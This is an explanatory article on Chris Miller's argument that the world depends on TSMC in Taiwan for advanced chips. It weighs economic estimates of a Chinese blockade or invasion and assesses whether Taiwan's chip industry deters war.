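# Chris Miller on Taiwan, TSMC and the risk of a cross-strait conflict

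## Why Miller says the world depends on one company in Taiwan

Chris Miller is an American economic historian, a professor at Tufts University's Fletcher School and a fellow of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think-tank. His history of the semiconductor industry, *Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology* (October 2022), is best known for its argument that nearly all of the most advanced processor chips come from one firm, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), and that most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims. The book won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award. Mak writes in *The ‘Chip War’ under Trump* that it was required reading for the Biden administration during the rollout of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that set aside $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories in the United States.

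Miller became interested in chips through his work on Russia. His three earlier books cover Gorbachev's failed attempt to save the Soviet economy, Putin's economic policy and Russia's ambitions in East Asia. He planned to write next about military technology, but he told the investment firm William Blair that he was puzzled by a Soviet failure. The Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and send people into space, yet it never mastered the precision-guided weapons that tipped the military balance late in the Cold War. Those weapons needed chips. The Soviets had fine physicists, plenty of capital and a large military market, but they had no consumer market and no foreign suppliers, so they copied Western chips. Because the industry improves exponentially, a copy that arrives five or ten years late is of little use. Miller concluded that no country makes good chips alone, and he has since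 applied that view to China, the United States and Taiwan itself.

Outside the university, Miller also advises people with money in the industry he writes about. His website lists advisory work for semiconductor startups and for Greenmantle, a consultancy that serves businesses and asset managers. PsiQuantum's *Dr. Chris Miller* also lists technology investors among those he advises.

### Chips, fabs and foundries

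A chip is a small piece of silicon with circuits carved into it. The circuits contain transistors, which are switches that produce a 1 when on and a 0 when off. All software is encoded in those two digits. The main chip in an iPhone of the early 2020s had about 15 billion transistors, each roughly the size of a virus. Processor chips, also called logic chips, do the computing. Memory chips store data, and analogue chips turn sound, images or radio waves into digits. Miller's argument is mostly about processors.

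A fab is a factory that makes chips. Its machines shine patterned light onto a silicon disc, called a wafer, and the light reacts with chemicals to carve shapes in the surface. Repeating this many times forms transistors. A foundry is a company that runs fabs for other firms and sells no chips of its own design. The industry labels each generation of its manufacturing process in nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer processes. "Leading-edge" chips are made with the newest process.

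The political dispute dates from 1949, when the Communists won China's civil war and the defeated Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan. The island governs itself and is now a democracy, but Beijing regards it as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force.

### How TSMC pulled ahead

Until the late 1980s, almost every chip company both designed and manufactured its products. Morris Chang, a Chinese-born engineer, had spent three decades at Texas Instruments and had missed the top job there when Taiwan's government approached him about starting a chip company. Miller told Klein (2023), in *The Most Amazing — and Dangerous — Technology in the World*, that Chang expected design and manufacturing to become so complex that companies would have to choose between them. Chang founded TSMC in 1987 with a promise that it would never design chips.

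That promise let customers hand over their designs without fear that their supplier would become a competitor. It also meant that a new design company no longer needed a factory and could instead hire some engineers, buy software and send the finished design to Taiwan. Apple, Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm all became TSMC customers.

The Taiwanese state played a large part in founding TSMC. Miller told Klein that the government put up half the capital and got local businesspeople to invest another 25 percent. In an interview for Oxford Political Review's *The World Would be Plunged into a Manufacturing Crisis Unseen Since 1929*, he said the government had pressured them to invest. He has sometimes said that the government itself supplied three quarters, which overstates its share; online reading notes on the book, titled *chip war*, put it at 48 percent. Miller calls the early TSMC "a project of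 the Taiwanese state", a line quoted in Goodreads' *Chip War Quotes*, but he does not go as far as crediting the state with the company's success. Taiwan's home market was far too small to support a chip industry, so TSMC had to win foreign customers, most of them American, from the start.

Scale also did much to concentrate chipmaking in a few firms. A chipmaker uses data from the chips it produces to refine its process, so the firm with the most orders tends to improve fastest, which brings it more orders. The cost of competing also kept rising. In a 2023 talk for the Carnegie Council, Miller put the cost of an advanced fab at about $20 billion, twice that of an aircraft carrier. The fab stays at the leading edge for only a couple of years, while a carrier serves for half a century. By 2023, only TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States were close to the leading edge.

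Miller says cheap labour explains little of this dependence. Around 70 percent of an advanced fab's lifetime cost goes on machines, which cost the same in Arizona as in Taiwan. He gives more weight to tax rules that favour heavy capital investment and to companies willing to make it. American firms found that designing chips was about as profitable as making them and needed far less money up front. Taiwan also built up a dense network of suppliers and construction crews that put up one fab after another. In *Waging the High-Stakes “Chip War”*, an interview with Pethokoukis from about 2024, Miller said that chips made at a small outpost elsewhere would cost more until it reached scale, which might take a decade.

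Then there is the problem of switching. Engineers design a chip to suit the process of the company that will make it. A firm such as Apple, which has most of its chips made by TSMC, cannot email the same files to Samsung; its engineers would have to rework the design around another company's specifications. Miller told Oxford Political Review only that such a move "wouldn't be an easy thing", without putting a time or a price on it. Taken alone, that describes an expensive inconvenience. It becomes a real dependence because of capacity. By Miller's count in 2023, Samsung made about a tenth of the most advanced processors and Intel's process was a generation or two behind, so most customers who redesigned their chips would have found nobody with room to make them.
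<br>

### What the 90 percent counts

Three figures recur in Miller's interviews, and they measure different things.

The famous figure is that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced processor chips. This narrow category excludes memory chips and the simple processors in cars and washing machines. The percentage also depends on which processors count as "most advanced".

Miller also gives a broader figure, which is that Taiwan provides over a third of the computing power the world adds each year. The book puts it at 37 percent, in a passage reproduced in Energy Skeptic's *Book review of “Chip War” and the Fragility of microchips*. This figure includes older kinds of chips, and Taiwan's share is lower because many other places make ordinary processors. Miller put Taiwan's share of production capacity for the older chips common in cars and household goods at 31 percent, and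 China's at 23 percent, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The War Over the World's Most Critical Technology*, an interview from around the time of the book's release.

In the same interview he said that almost all the graphics processors (GPUs) running artificial intelligence in data centres come from Taiwan. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI systems, had TSMC make all its leading models. In *China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Miller (2025) said that even Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, relied on smuggled chips from Taiwan for most or all of its GPUs.

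So the 31 percent is the relevant figure for a carmaker worried about its own supply, and the figure close to 100 is the relevant one for a company building AI data centres. The figures can also change independently. The 37 percent predates the AI boom, and since AI processors provide a lot of computing power and nearly all of them came from Taiwan, the island's share of new computing power is probably higher today. The 90 percent could have stayed the same over that period.

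It does seem to have stayed there. In mid-2025, Mak still put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 90 percent, around the 2022 level. There is little sign of a Chinese challenger in these chips. In his testimony, Miller cited a review by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, of published estimates. The median estimates put China's capacity for chips more advanced than the 7-nanometre generation at less than 5 percent of "the West's" in 2026 and 2027. "The West" has to include Taiwan for this comparison to make sense.

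The newest independent figure is from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, which put TSMC's share of the foundry market at a record 72.5 percent in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9 percent and SMIC, the leading Chinese foundry, 5.4 percent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). These are shares of revenue from making chips for other firms, on old and new processes alike, and they exclude chips that a company such as Intel makes for itself. Because an advanced wafer sells for far more than an old one, TSMC's share of revenue is higher than its share of chips made would be. Even so, TSMC took in about $40.2 billion in the quarter, against Samsung's $3.26 billion. Su Yuan-he (2026), reporting the same data for the Taiwanese news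 site Newtalk, noted that orders for AI servers were keeping TSMC's 3-nanometre and 5/4-nanometre lines full.

Miller uses "TSMC" and "Taiwan" almost interchangeably, which was harmless in 2022. TSMC now makes some advanced chips in Arizona, so the company's share and the island's are no longer quite the same. The difference is still small for AI hardware, at least in the view of David Feith of the Hudson Institute, who said in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's role remained irreplaceable (Focus Taiwan, *U.S.-China tech rivalry hinges on innovation, industrial power*, 2026).

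### Is it worse than depending on oil?

Miller often compares chips to oil. He told William Blair that Saudi Arabia produces 10 to 15 percent of the world's oil, while Taiwan makes 90 percent of the most advanced chips. He would even call chips more politically influential than oil.

This comparison is a little unfair because it sets Saudi Arabia's share of all oil against Taiwan's share of only the top end of the chip market. The matching figure for Taiwan, its 37 percent share of new computing power, is well above Saudi Arabia's share of oil but slightly below the 40 percent that Miller gives in the book for OPEC, the oil exporters' group. By market share alone, Taiwan looks about as powerful as OPEC, which the world has lived with since 1960.

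The better argument is that chips are harder to substitute than oil. One barrel of oil will do roughly the same job as another of similar grade, so a refinery that loses its Saudi supply can bid for Norwegian or Brazilian oil, and governments keep reserves for emergencies. By contrast, during the chip shortage of 2020 and 2021, carmakers parked thousands of nearly finished vehicles because each lacked one particular chip, and a surplus of other chips did not help. Stockpiling is also of limited use. A company can store a few months' supply of a part it knows it will need, but next year's processor does not exist yet, and this year's processors lose value quickly. Miller proposed a similar general test, which he called "supply elasticity", in the discussion after a lecture he gave in February 2026, summarised in *Chips and Chokepoints* (Regan, 2026). By this test, dependence on a foreign product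 is tolerable if there are several sources or if producers elsewhere can easily make more, and advanced chips meet neither condition.

Dependence on oil is more dangerous in one respect, though. An economy uses up its oil, so losing the supply would stop lorries within weeks. Phones and data centres that already have their chips would keep working, so losing Taiwan would halt production of new devices long before it affected most existing ones.

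### Taiwan's own suppliers

TSMC could not run its fabs on Taiwanese equipment. Miller says five companies dominate the most advanced chipmaking tools: three American, one Dutch and one Japanese. He also counts three American firms that supply most of the design software. The Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns. Each machine costs around $150 million and takes several aircraft to move. In a 2023 email interview with Noahpinion, *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"*, Miller said that ASML needed three decades to develop the technology and that its staff are on site at all times to keep the machines going.

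Taiwan therefore depends on other countries too, and its fabs would stop without supplies from Japan, the United States and Europe. By Miller's own evidence, ASML is even more of a monopoly than TSMC, and "the world depends on one company" is shorthand for a supply chain that relies on a single company at several points. He singles out TSMC because China claims Taiwan, while ASML's home country, the Netherlands, faces no such claim from a neighbour.

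Taiwan was once a less alarming place to build a factory. Miller (2023) told the British website UnHerd that over twenty years TSMC kept adding capacity there while China's forces grew and the United States lost much of its military advantage around the island. He said that anyone could have predicted the winner of a war there at the start of that period, but nobody could by 2023. He laid much of the blame on Washington for letting its deterrent weaken. On this account, the concentration of fabs looks like a reasonable business decision that became risky as the military balance shifted.

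He has been more critical of TSMC's customers. In the 2024 interview he accused the American technology industry of "irresponsibly" leaving the problem to others. He thinks company boards expect shareholders to punish them for paying more to manufacture outside Taiwan, but to forgive them for a disaster that hits every competitor at once. He thinks they also assume that the government would step in.

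## What a blockade or invasion would cost, and how likely Miller thinks one is

Miller expects a blockade or invasion of Taiwan to disrupt electronics first and then other industries. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that the world's smartphone production would fall by "far more than half". PC production would fall less because Intel makes its own processors, mostly in the United States, Ireland and Israel. In *Chip War* Miller estimates that about a third of PC processor production would stop, including the chips that Apple and AMD design. AI processors for new data centres would be hard to get, and the rollout of 5G phone networks would almost halt.

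Cars and household appliances mostly use older processors. A blockade would remove Taiwan's 31 percent of the world's capacity to make these, and a war could remove China's 23 percent as well.

### One missing chip

Miller expects the damage to go well beyond those percentages, because a car missing even one chip can't be sold. In 2021 carmakers built about 7.7 million fewer vehicles than they could have, according to the extracts from his book in Energy Skeptic. The Taipei Times (2023) put the shortage's cost to the American economy that year at $240 billion, or about 1 percent of GDP. Yet the world made 13 percent more chips in 2021 than in 2020. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and by the time they wanted the chips again, the fabs were busy with other customers. If mismatched orders could do that in a record year for production, losing a third of supply would be much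 worse.

Suppose a product needs ten different chips, and each has a 31 percent chance of coming from Taiwan, independently of the other nine. The chance that none of them comes from Taiwan is 0.69 to the tenth power, or about 2 percent. If a blockade cut off Taiwan's chips, about 98 percent of such products would lack at least one part, even though only 31 percent of the chips had disappeared.

The independence assumption makes this look worse than it would be. A manufacturer that buys one chip from a Taiwanese foundry probably buys several there, so Taiwanese chips are concentrated in some products and absent from others. With complete concentration, 69 percent of products would contain no Taiwanese chips, so the real share is somewhere between 2 and 69 percent. The example also treats every Taiwanese chip as irreplaceable, but many older chips have a second source or a near substitute.

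Cars may be less exposed than Miller's 31 percent suggests. According to Bloomberg Economics (2026), Taiwan supplies about 18 percent of the chips that carmakers use, and battery-electric cars rely heavily on chips of the 28-nanometre generation or older, which other countries can replace more easily than the newest ones. Using 18 percent instead of 31 percent in the example raises the share of unaffected products from 2 to about 14 percent. The report's estimates for phones are as bleak as Miller's. A war could cut global smartphone sales by as much as 80 percent and Apple's iPhone sales by more than 90 percent.

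Miller writes that replacing Taiwan's lost capacity would take "at least half a decade", since new fabs need trained staff and machines that only a few companies make. Those machines also contain chips, and during the shortage of 2021 and 2022, ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials both reported delays because they could not get enough of them. Losing Taiwan's fabs would therefore leave toolmakers short of parts for the machines needed to replace those fabs.

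Miller estimates the cost of losing Taiwan's fabs in "The Taiwan Dilemma", the book's last chapter. Without them, he writes, the world would produce 37 percent less computing power over the following year. He thinks this could well cost more than the Covid-19 pandemic and its lockdowns, with a total "measured in the trillions". He calls these back-of-the-envelope calculations, which is fair, because he doesn't work out the steps from lost computing power to trillions in losses.

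### How the economic models compare

In an interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, Miller said that losing Taiwan's chips would be the worst disruption to manufacturing output since the Great Depression. He made a considerably stronger claim in UnHerd's interview *How America can win the Chip Wars* (2023), where he described a crisis "equivalent to the Great Depression" in its shock to manufacturing.

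The best-known estimates come from Bloomberg Economics, which in January 2024 put the cost of a blockade at $5 trillion and of a war at $10 trillion. MUFG's *Elevated Geopolitical Risk in the Taiwan Strait* (2024) equates these to about 5 and 10 percent of world GDP. Bloomberg's February 2026 update changed the percentages little and put the cost of a war at $10.6 trillion in its first year. The update gives the cost of a blockade only as a percentage of GDP, which works out to about $5.9 trillion using the same GDP figure as for a war.

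| Loss of GDP in the first year | World | United States | China | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher tension without a major crisis | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.6% | not given |
| Blockade lasting a year | 5.3% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 12.5% |
| War between the US and China | 9.6% | 6.6% | 11% | 40% (assumed) |

The economists first remove Taiwan's chips from the world's supply, which they count as 62 percent of cutting-edge processors and 31 percent of less advanced ones. (The 62 percent is well below Miller's 90 percent, presumably because it covers a wider range of processors.) They then cut the output of chip-using industries roughly in proportion to the missing supply. In a blockade, production of smartphones and other advanced electronics falls by 60 percent, and that of cars and home electronics by 30 percent. They calculate the knock-on losses, such as a steelmaker's lost sales to car plants, from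 tables of what each industry buys from the others. They also add a trade shock, using tariffs to represent sanctions, and a financial shock, modeled as a jump in stock-market volatility.

The industries that use chips directly account for 5.3 percent of world output, which is coincidentally also the total loss from a blockade. Cutting their production by 30 to 60 percent would remove only 1.6 to 3.2 percent of world output. The rest of the loss comes from knock-on effects, trade and finance, which are harder to estimate than the number of missing chips.

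Cutting output in line with chip supply is also a milder assumption than it may seem. If 31 percent of chips vanish and output falls by about 31 percent, all the remaining chips must have gone into finished products. That would not happen in the ten-chip example, although Bloomberg Economics says its assumption captures the "golden screw", the trade's name for a part without which production stops. When the economists tested the extreme case, in which every industry that depends on chips shuts down completely, the loss from a war rose above 15 percent of world GDP. *Xi, Biden and the $10 Trillion Cost of War Over Taiwan*, the 2024 version, also lists reasons why the damage might be smaller: stockpiles, extra production elsewhere and manufacturers finding ways around a missing part.

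The estimate for the blockade depends most on how long it lasts. In the model it lasts a full year, partly to make the scenarios comparable, but according to the report a real one would probably end much sooner. If the cost is proportional to the length, a three-month blockade would cost about 1.3 percent of world GDP, compared with the roughly 3 percent by which the world economy shrank in 2020.

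So the first of Miller's two comparisons is reasonably well supported for a long blockade or a war. Duke University researchers, who modelled quarantine, blockade and regional war separately, also concluded that the economic fallout could exceed that of both 2009 and 2020. The claim of equivalence has less support. American industrial production roughly halved between 1929 and 1932, and none of Bloomberg's main scenarios shows a fall close to that size for manufacturing as a whole. In November 2023, Taiwan News reported Miller as saying that a blockade would do trillions of dollars of damage in the first couple of quarters. That claim is better supported, since half of a $5 trillion annual loss is $2.5 trillion.

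### How much of the loss is about chips?

Rhodium Group's *The Global Economic Disruptions from a Taiwan Conflict* is more useful for this question because it separates the losses by source. Rhodium, a New York research firm, examined a blockade that halted all of Taiwan's trade and found "well over two trillion dollars" of yearly economic activity at risk. The largest part, $1.6 trillion, is revenue that makers of phones, computers, cars and similar goods would lose without Taiwanese chips. Another $565 billion is Taiwan's other trade, and the last $270 billion is Chinese trade that would be lost as nervous banks stopped financing shipments. By this count, chips account for about two thirds of the total.

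Rhodium's total can't be compared directly with Bloomberg's, which is more than twice as large, because it measures company revenue rather than GDP. The $1.6 trillion includes the full price of an unsold phone, even the parts that come from elsewhere, whereas GDP would include only the value added at each stage. But Rhodium also leaves out knock-on effects, sanctions and any fighting, and calls its figure a minimum.

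G7 sanctions on Chinese financial institutions could alone disrupt $3 trillion in trade and financial flows, according to an Atlantic Council estimate cited in Stimson Center's *Would Anyone “Win” a Taiwan Conflict?* A conflict could also disrupt shipping through the Taiwan Strait, which carries nearly $1.3 trillion of Chinese trade, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies report covered in IANS's *China to face huge economic costs if Taiwan Strait is blocked* (2026). Neither figure can simply be added to Bloomberg's, because not all disrupted trade and financial flows are lost output, and some of the same trade would be counted twice.

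Chips therefore account for most of the cost of a blockade but a smaller share of the cost of a war. Bloomberg's war scenario costs 4.3 percent of world GDP more than its blockade scenario, and much of the difference comes from an end to trade between the United States and China, closed ports across East Asia and a deeper financial panic. Miller briefly acknowledges in the book that a war could also cut off China's vast electronics assembly industry. But his main claim is about losing access to Taiwan's chips, and he tends to apply it to both a blockade and a war.

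### What happens to the fabs

For the chip supply, a quarantine, a blockade and an invasion differ mainly in how long the fabs would be out of action.

In a quarantine, China's coast guard would inspect some of the ships bound for Taiwan and present this as customs enforcement. The fabs would stay intact and could keep running as long as chemicals, spare parts and fuel arrived. If China ended the inspections, output could recover almost at once. In "The Taiwan Dilemma", Miller describes a case in which China's navy checks a fraction of the ships, the United States hesitates to shoot first, and Beijing then demands that TSMC make chips for Huawei again. The world would still get its chips in that scenario, but China would have a say over who received them.

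A blockade would use force or the threat of it to stop far more traffic. Bloomberg Economics expects chip stocks elsewhere to run out within weeks. The fabs might be undamaged but idle because they lacked imported supplies, and exports could take months to restart after the blockade lifted. Miller's estimate of half a decade does not apply here, because nobody would have to rebuild anything.

An invasion could wreck Taiwan's fabs. Many military targets in Taiwan are close to industrial sites, so even precise strikes could damage those sites. Cyberattacks could cut the fabs' power and water, and engineers might refuse to work under fire. Miller thinks "a handful of explosions", deliberate or accidental, could do as much harm as a major earthquake. He also describes a campaign of air and missile strikes that could disarm Taiwan within days without severely damaging its productive capacity.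 How long chip supplies were disrupted in that case would depend more on what happened after the strikes than on the strikes themselves.

Miller considers the mildest of these scenarios the most likely. AmCham Taiwan's *All Eyes on the Global Semiconductor Industry* (2023) summarises his conclusion in the book that China will probably keep using limited military pressure to wear Taiwan down. The costs in the trillions that the same chapter describes would come from a much less likely event.

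### Pressure short of war, and the Strait of Hormuz

Eyck Freymann, a researcher at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, focuses on this kind of pressure in his 2026 book *Defending Taiwan*. He sees a greater danger in Beijing combining economic pressure, military signals and market panic to isolate the island than in an invasion, which has been Washington's main worry. In Fox News' *Hormuz chaos sparks warning China could strangle Taiwan without firing shot*, he warns that China could "squeeze, isolate, and coerce Taiwan into submission" without firing a shot. Others have made similar predictions, including the American senator Tammy Duckworth, who said that a blockade in 2028, perhaps under the guise of maritime safety, was more likely than an invasion, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *Duckworth warns China may opt for economic blockade of Taiwan in 2028* (2026).

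This argument gained support in 2026, when Iran, at war with the United States and Israel, disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz without sinking many ships or closing the strait completely. Hanacek and Richards, in *Asymmetric Spending*, attribute the disruption to selective strikes, harassment, volatile insurance costs and uncertainty. Owners, insurers and crews decided that the voyage was not worth the risk. A partial quarantine of Taiwan could likewise keep away many more ships than the coast guard stopped.

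But Iran was at war and hit some ships during the Hormuz disruption, so the episode is poor evidence that inspections and threats alone would have the same effect. The geography and cargo also differ. Ships have no other way out of the Gulf by sea, whereas Taiwan has an ocean coast as well as the strait, so China would have to patrol the waters to the north, south and east too. Oil leaves the Gulf in tankers, while finished chips are light and valuable enough to travel by air. Disrupting shipping would affect the fabs indirectly, by limiting their supplies and the imported fuel that generates much of Taiwan's electricity.

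Comparing trade volumes can mislead about how much damage a Taiwan Strait crisis would do. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump should not weaken U.S. support for Taiwan at Beijing summit*, a May 2026 column, says that roughly 20 percent of global commerce passes through the strait and only about 8 percent through Hormuz, and concludes that closing the Taiwan Strait would do more damage. But much of that traffic has nothing to do with Taiwan, and in a crisis confined to the strait it could sail around the island, though this would take more time and fuel. Rerouting ships would not restore the supply of chips, because the problem would be at the factory.

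### Miller's 20 percent

In March 2023 UnHerd's interviewer asked Miller whether there would be a major military standoff around Taiwan within five years, leading to "major global hostility". Miller thought the most likely outcome was a period of tension without such a standoff. He put the chance of a standoff at 20 percent, which he said was much higher than his estimate five years earlier.

The five years end in March 2028. If the risk were spread evenly, a 20 percent chance over the whole period would mean about 4.4 percent a year. By December 2026 China had held several large exercises around the island, but no standoff of the kind the interviewer described had occurred. At that rate, the chance of one in the remaining 15 months is a little over 5 percent.

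Miller probably would not accept the even spread. In mid-2025 he told Mak that the threat had intensified since 2022, because China's forces had grown and its own chip factories were giving it "some insurance" against the loss of Taiwan's. He did not think either the government or companies were "pricing in the risk". He gave no new percentage. In *Why investors need to take Taiwan chipmaker risk 'seriously'*, an undated television interview with Lipton and Hyman, he said of the timing that "nobody really knows".

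Bloomberg Economics calls the probability of a war low for now and that of a total blockade also low, and considers a further rise in tension the most likely of its five scenarios. The Inquirer's columnist, citing press reports and her contacts, wrote that neither American nor Taiwanese intelligence believed Xi Jinping sought or would be able to invade the main island within the next couple of years. These views are consistent with Miller's 20 percent chance of a standoff, which is a much broader category than a blockade or an invasion, but they suggest that his number is too high to use for either of those.

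Miller later told UnHerd that a 20 percent probability of both a dangerous military situation and a Depression-sized crisis justified spending a lot of money to prevent them. Using Bloomberg's original figure of $5 trillion for a blockade, a 20 percent probability gives an expected cost of $1 trillion, or $200 billion for each of the five years.

The argument is weak in its step from the standoff to the economic crisis, because Taiwan kept exporting chips through two earlier periods of military tension. In 1996, the United States sent an aircraft carrier to the area in response to Chinese missile tests and drills. In August 2022, China held large exercises around the island after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taipei.

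Suppose, for illustration, that 75 percent of standoffs pass without stopping chip exports, 20 percent turn into a year-long blockade and 5 percent into a war. Miller's 20 percent chance of a standoff then becomes a 4 percent chance of losing $5 trillion and a 1 percent chance of losing $10 trillion. The expected loss is $200 billion plus $100 billion, or $300 billion, which is less than a third of the first answer. Shorter blockades would reduce it further. The $300 billion is still more than seven times the $39 billion in the CHIPS Act, although a subsidy is worth only the part of the loss it would prevent.

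## Whether Taiwan's chip industry deters a war

Some people in Taiwan hope that costs on this scale make an attack less likely. They call this idea the "silicon shield", a term that the United States Institute of Peace podcast episode *‘Silicon Shield’* links to the journalist Craig Addison. It combines the claims that China holds back because it would lose the chips too and that the United States would fight to keep them. Columbia Political Review's *The Erosion of the Silicon Shield* (2021) makes a similar combined argument, saying that a break in supply would hurt the attacker and also draw dependent countries to Taiwan's defence. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, China might fear losing the chips even if it expected the United States to stay out.

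Tsai Ing-wen, Taiwan's president from 2016 to 2024, gave the idea official backing. In October 2021 she published an essay in the American magazine Foreign Affairs (Office of the President of Taiwan, *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy*, 2021). According to Columbia Political Review, she has described the shield as a way for Taiwan to protect itself from disruption by authoritarian regimes. A year after the essay, she said that the superpowers' shared dependence on Taiwanese chips was "not a risk" but the key to reorganising the global industry (Taipei Times, 2022). She did not promise in either statement that chips would prevent an invasion.

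### What China would lose

China has a lot to lose. It was importing more than $400 billion of chips a year in 2023, and its factories assemble phones and computers around Taiwanese processors. In Bloomberg's model, a year-long blockade costs China nearly three times as large a share of GDP as it costs the United States. Much of that cost would be automatic, because fabs stop without imported chemicals and spare parts, whereas sanctions require governments to agree. The Global Taiwan Institute's *Taiwan Must Erect New Pillars of Deterrence* (2021) lists the "silicon shield" as the newest pillar of the island's deterrence, and argues that foreign staff add to it because an attack could kill them.

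Miller told the Council on Foreign Relations that he hoped Tsai was right but wasn't sure. He gave UnHerd two reasons for doubt in March 2023. The Chinese Communist Party has wanted Taiwan since before chips were invented, and its leaders talk about national rejuvenation rather than technology. He also said history gives little support for trusting "mutual-assured economic destruction" to keep the peace, because many leaders have thought a war was worth its economic cost or have underestimated that cost.

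His first reason explains why China might attack, but not how much China would lose by attacking. A government can want something for decades and still decide it would lose too much by taking it, which is roughly how Beijing has behaved towards Taiwan since 1949.

The argument about costs is stronger. McCallion (2022), a fellow at Defense Priorities, a Washington think-tank that favours military restraint, makes it in *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan*. He argues that if the loss of chips can deter Beijing, Beijing will wait until it can make its own, and that if Beijing is willing to accept a war with the United States, which would cost far more, the loss of chips won't stop it. He cites a 2016 estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that a year of severe war would reduce China's GDP by 25 to 35 percent.

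Taiwan's chip industry can deter a war only if losing the chips would raise the cost above what China's leader will accept. Suppose a war would cost China 10 percent of GDP without the loss of chips and 13 percent with it. A leader willing to lose 5 percent would not attack in either case, and a leader willing to lose 20 percent would attack in both. The chips change the decision only for a leader whose limit is between 10 and 13 percent, and that range narrows as the other costs of war grow in comparison.

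Taiwan's chip industry should be best at deterring a blockade, because chips account for most of the damage a blockade would do. It should be less effective against an invasion, where fighting and sanctions add so much more damage, and hardly effective at all against a quarantine that leaves the fabs running. That is awkward for supporters of the "silicon shield" idea, because Miller thinks China is most likely to use limited pressure.

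David Sacks, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations (not the investor who has advised Donald Trump on AI), takes a similar position in the council's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?*. He calls Taiwan's chips a "brake" on hostilities but doubts they are a shield. If Taiwan formally declared independence, he writes, China would almost certainly attack regardless of the economic fallout. In the example's terms, Beijing's limit would rise sharply as soon as it thought it was about to lose Taiwan for good.

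Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, was more dismissive. He told the New York Times that semiconductors would neither lead China to invade Taiwan nor stop it from invading, a remark quoted in the Taipei Times (2023).

### Germany's bet on Russian gas

Miller's main example of economic ties failing to prevent war is Germany's bet that buying Russian energy would make Russia more peaceful. Russia invaded Ukraine anyway in 2022. He told Oxford Political Review that people had "clung to" the belief in peace through interdependence without seriously questioning it.

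One failure shows that interdependence can fail to prevent war, but not that it has no effect, because nobody can list the wars that trade prevented. One failure is enough to support Miller's more cautious statement that he is "far from confident" in the shield. His broader claim that economic ties "often" fail to keep the peace needs more cases.

How much Russia gave up is also in some doubt. Miller says it chose to ruin the future of its gas industry, while Pham and Scholten (2026) say in *The Chain of Peace* that it redirected its energy exports with "manageable disruption". Both can be right, because tankers can take oil to new buyers in Asia, but a pipeline to Germany can't deliver gas anywhere else. If Russia's overall loss was manageable, though, the invasion is weaker evidence of how a country would act when facing a loss it could not manage.

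Another difference is that China would be attacking its supplier, whereas Russia attacked Ukraine and its big customer was Germany. Moscow could hope that Germany would keep buying, as it had after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. China could hardly expect TSMC to keep delivering during an invasion, so the threat of losing the chips is more believable than the threat of losing German customers was.

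The risk of misjudgment is the lesson from the Russian case that best applies to Taiwan. Vladimir Putin seems to have expected a short war. A Chinese leader who expected to disarm Taiwan within days, with the fabs intact, might also expect to lose few chips. Miller added that Xi Jinping does not necessarily calculate as Putin does.

### Research on trade and war

Phuong Pham, a doctoral student at the University of Rochester, and Melle Scholten, a lecturer at the University of Twente, argue that the deterrent effect depends on what countries trade, not how much. An army that captures an oil field gets the oil, but a captured TSMC fab would still need Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals and American software. Pham and Scholten therefore prefer the term "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation of interlocked shields, to "silicon shield". They write that China would have a reason to invade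 and take over the fabs if TSMC could make advanced chips from Taiwanese inputs alone.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026), published in the Review of International Political Economy, examines all international crises and whether each one escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis, a method that involves recording which conditions were present in each case, such as a certain kind of trade between the two sides, and looking for combinations that consistently go with the outcome. It also includes a case study of the chip supply chain and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington. The paper concludes that production chains spread over several countries generally promote peace, and do so more than ordinary trade.

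The result is evidence against the blanket claim that economic ties don't restrain governments, but it is limited as evidence about Taiwan. The study covers only crises, so it can't count disputes that trade kept from becoming crises. Countries that share complex production chains also tend to be rich and to have other reasons to avoid war, and these influences are hard to separate by comparing cases. Pham and Scholten themselves say that intact supply chains would not rule out a conflict over Taiwan.

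Their argument also conflates two effects. China's inability to operate captured fabs removes a reason to invade only if Beijing wants Taiwan for its chips, and Miller, Sacks and McCallion all think it does not. Losing the chips it now buys would hurt China whatever its motive.

A large statistical study by Gallea and Rohner (2021), *Globalization mitigates the risk of conflict caused by strategic territory*, reached a similar conclusion to Pham and Scholten's. It measured the strategic importance of locations worldwide and tested how this affects the risk of armed conflict. Strategic locations were less prone to conflict when international trade was more open. This is somewhat reassuring for Taiwan, which lies beside a major shipping route, but a global average is weak evidence of how a government will act toward territory it considers its own.

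### Would the United States fight for chips?

Some Taiwanese argue that their security guarantee exists only because of semiconductors. Miller told Oxford Political Review that this was "a complete misreading of history", because the United States had committed itself to Taiwan's defence before the first chips existed. *There is no such thing as a “silicon shield”* (2025), an opinion piece in the Taipei Times, makes much the same argument and adds that the myth works against Taiwan.

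The history partly supports him. In June 1950 President Truman sent the US Navy into the Taiwan Strait, eight years before the first integrated circuit. But he had ruled out getting involved that January, and changed course only when the Korean War began. The defence treaty that followed lapsed at the start of 1980, after Washington recognised the government in Beijing, and the United States has since deliberately left open whether it would fight for Taiwan. So Washington has supported Taiwan without needing its chips, and has also reduced that support when its interests changed. This history doesn't show how much weight a president would give to chips today, though Miller expects them to be "part of any calculus".

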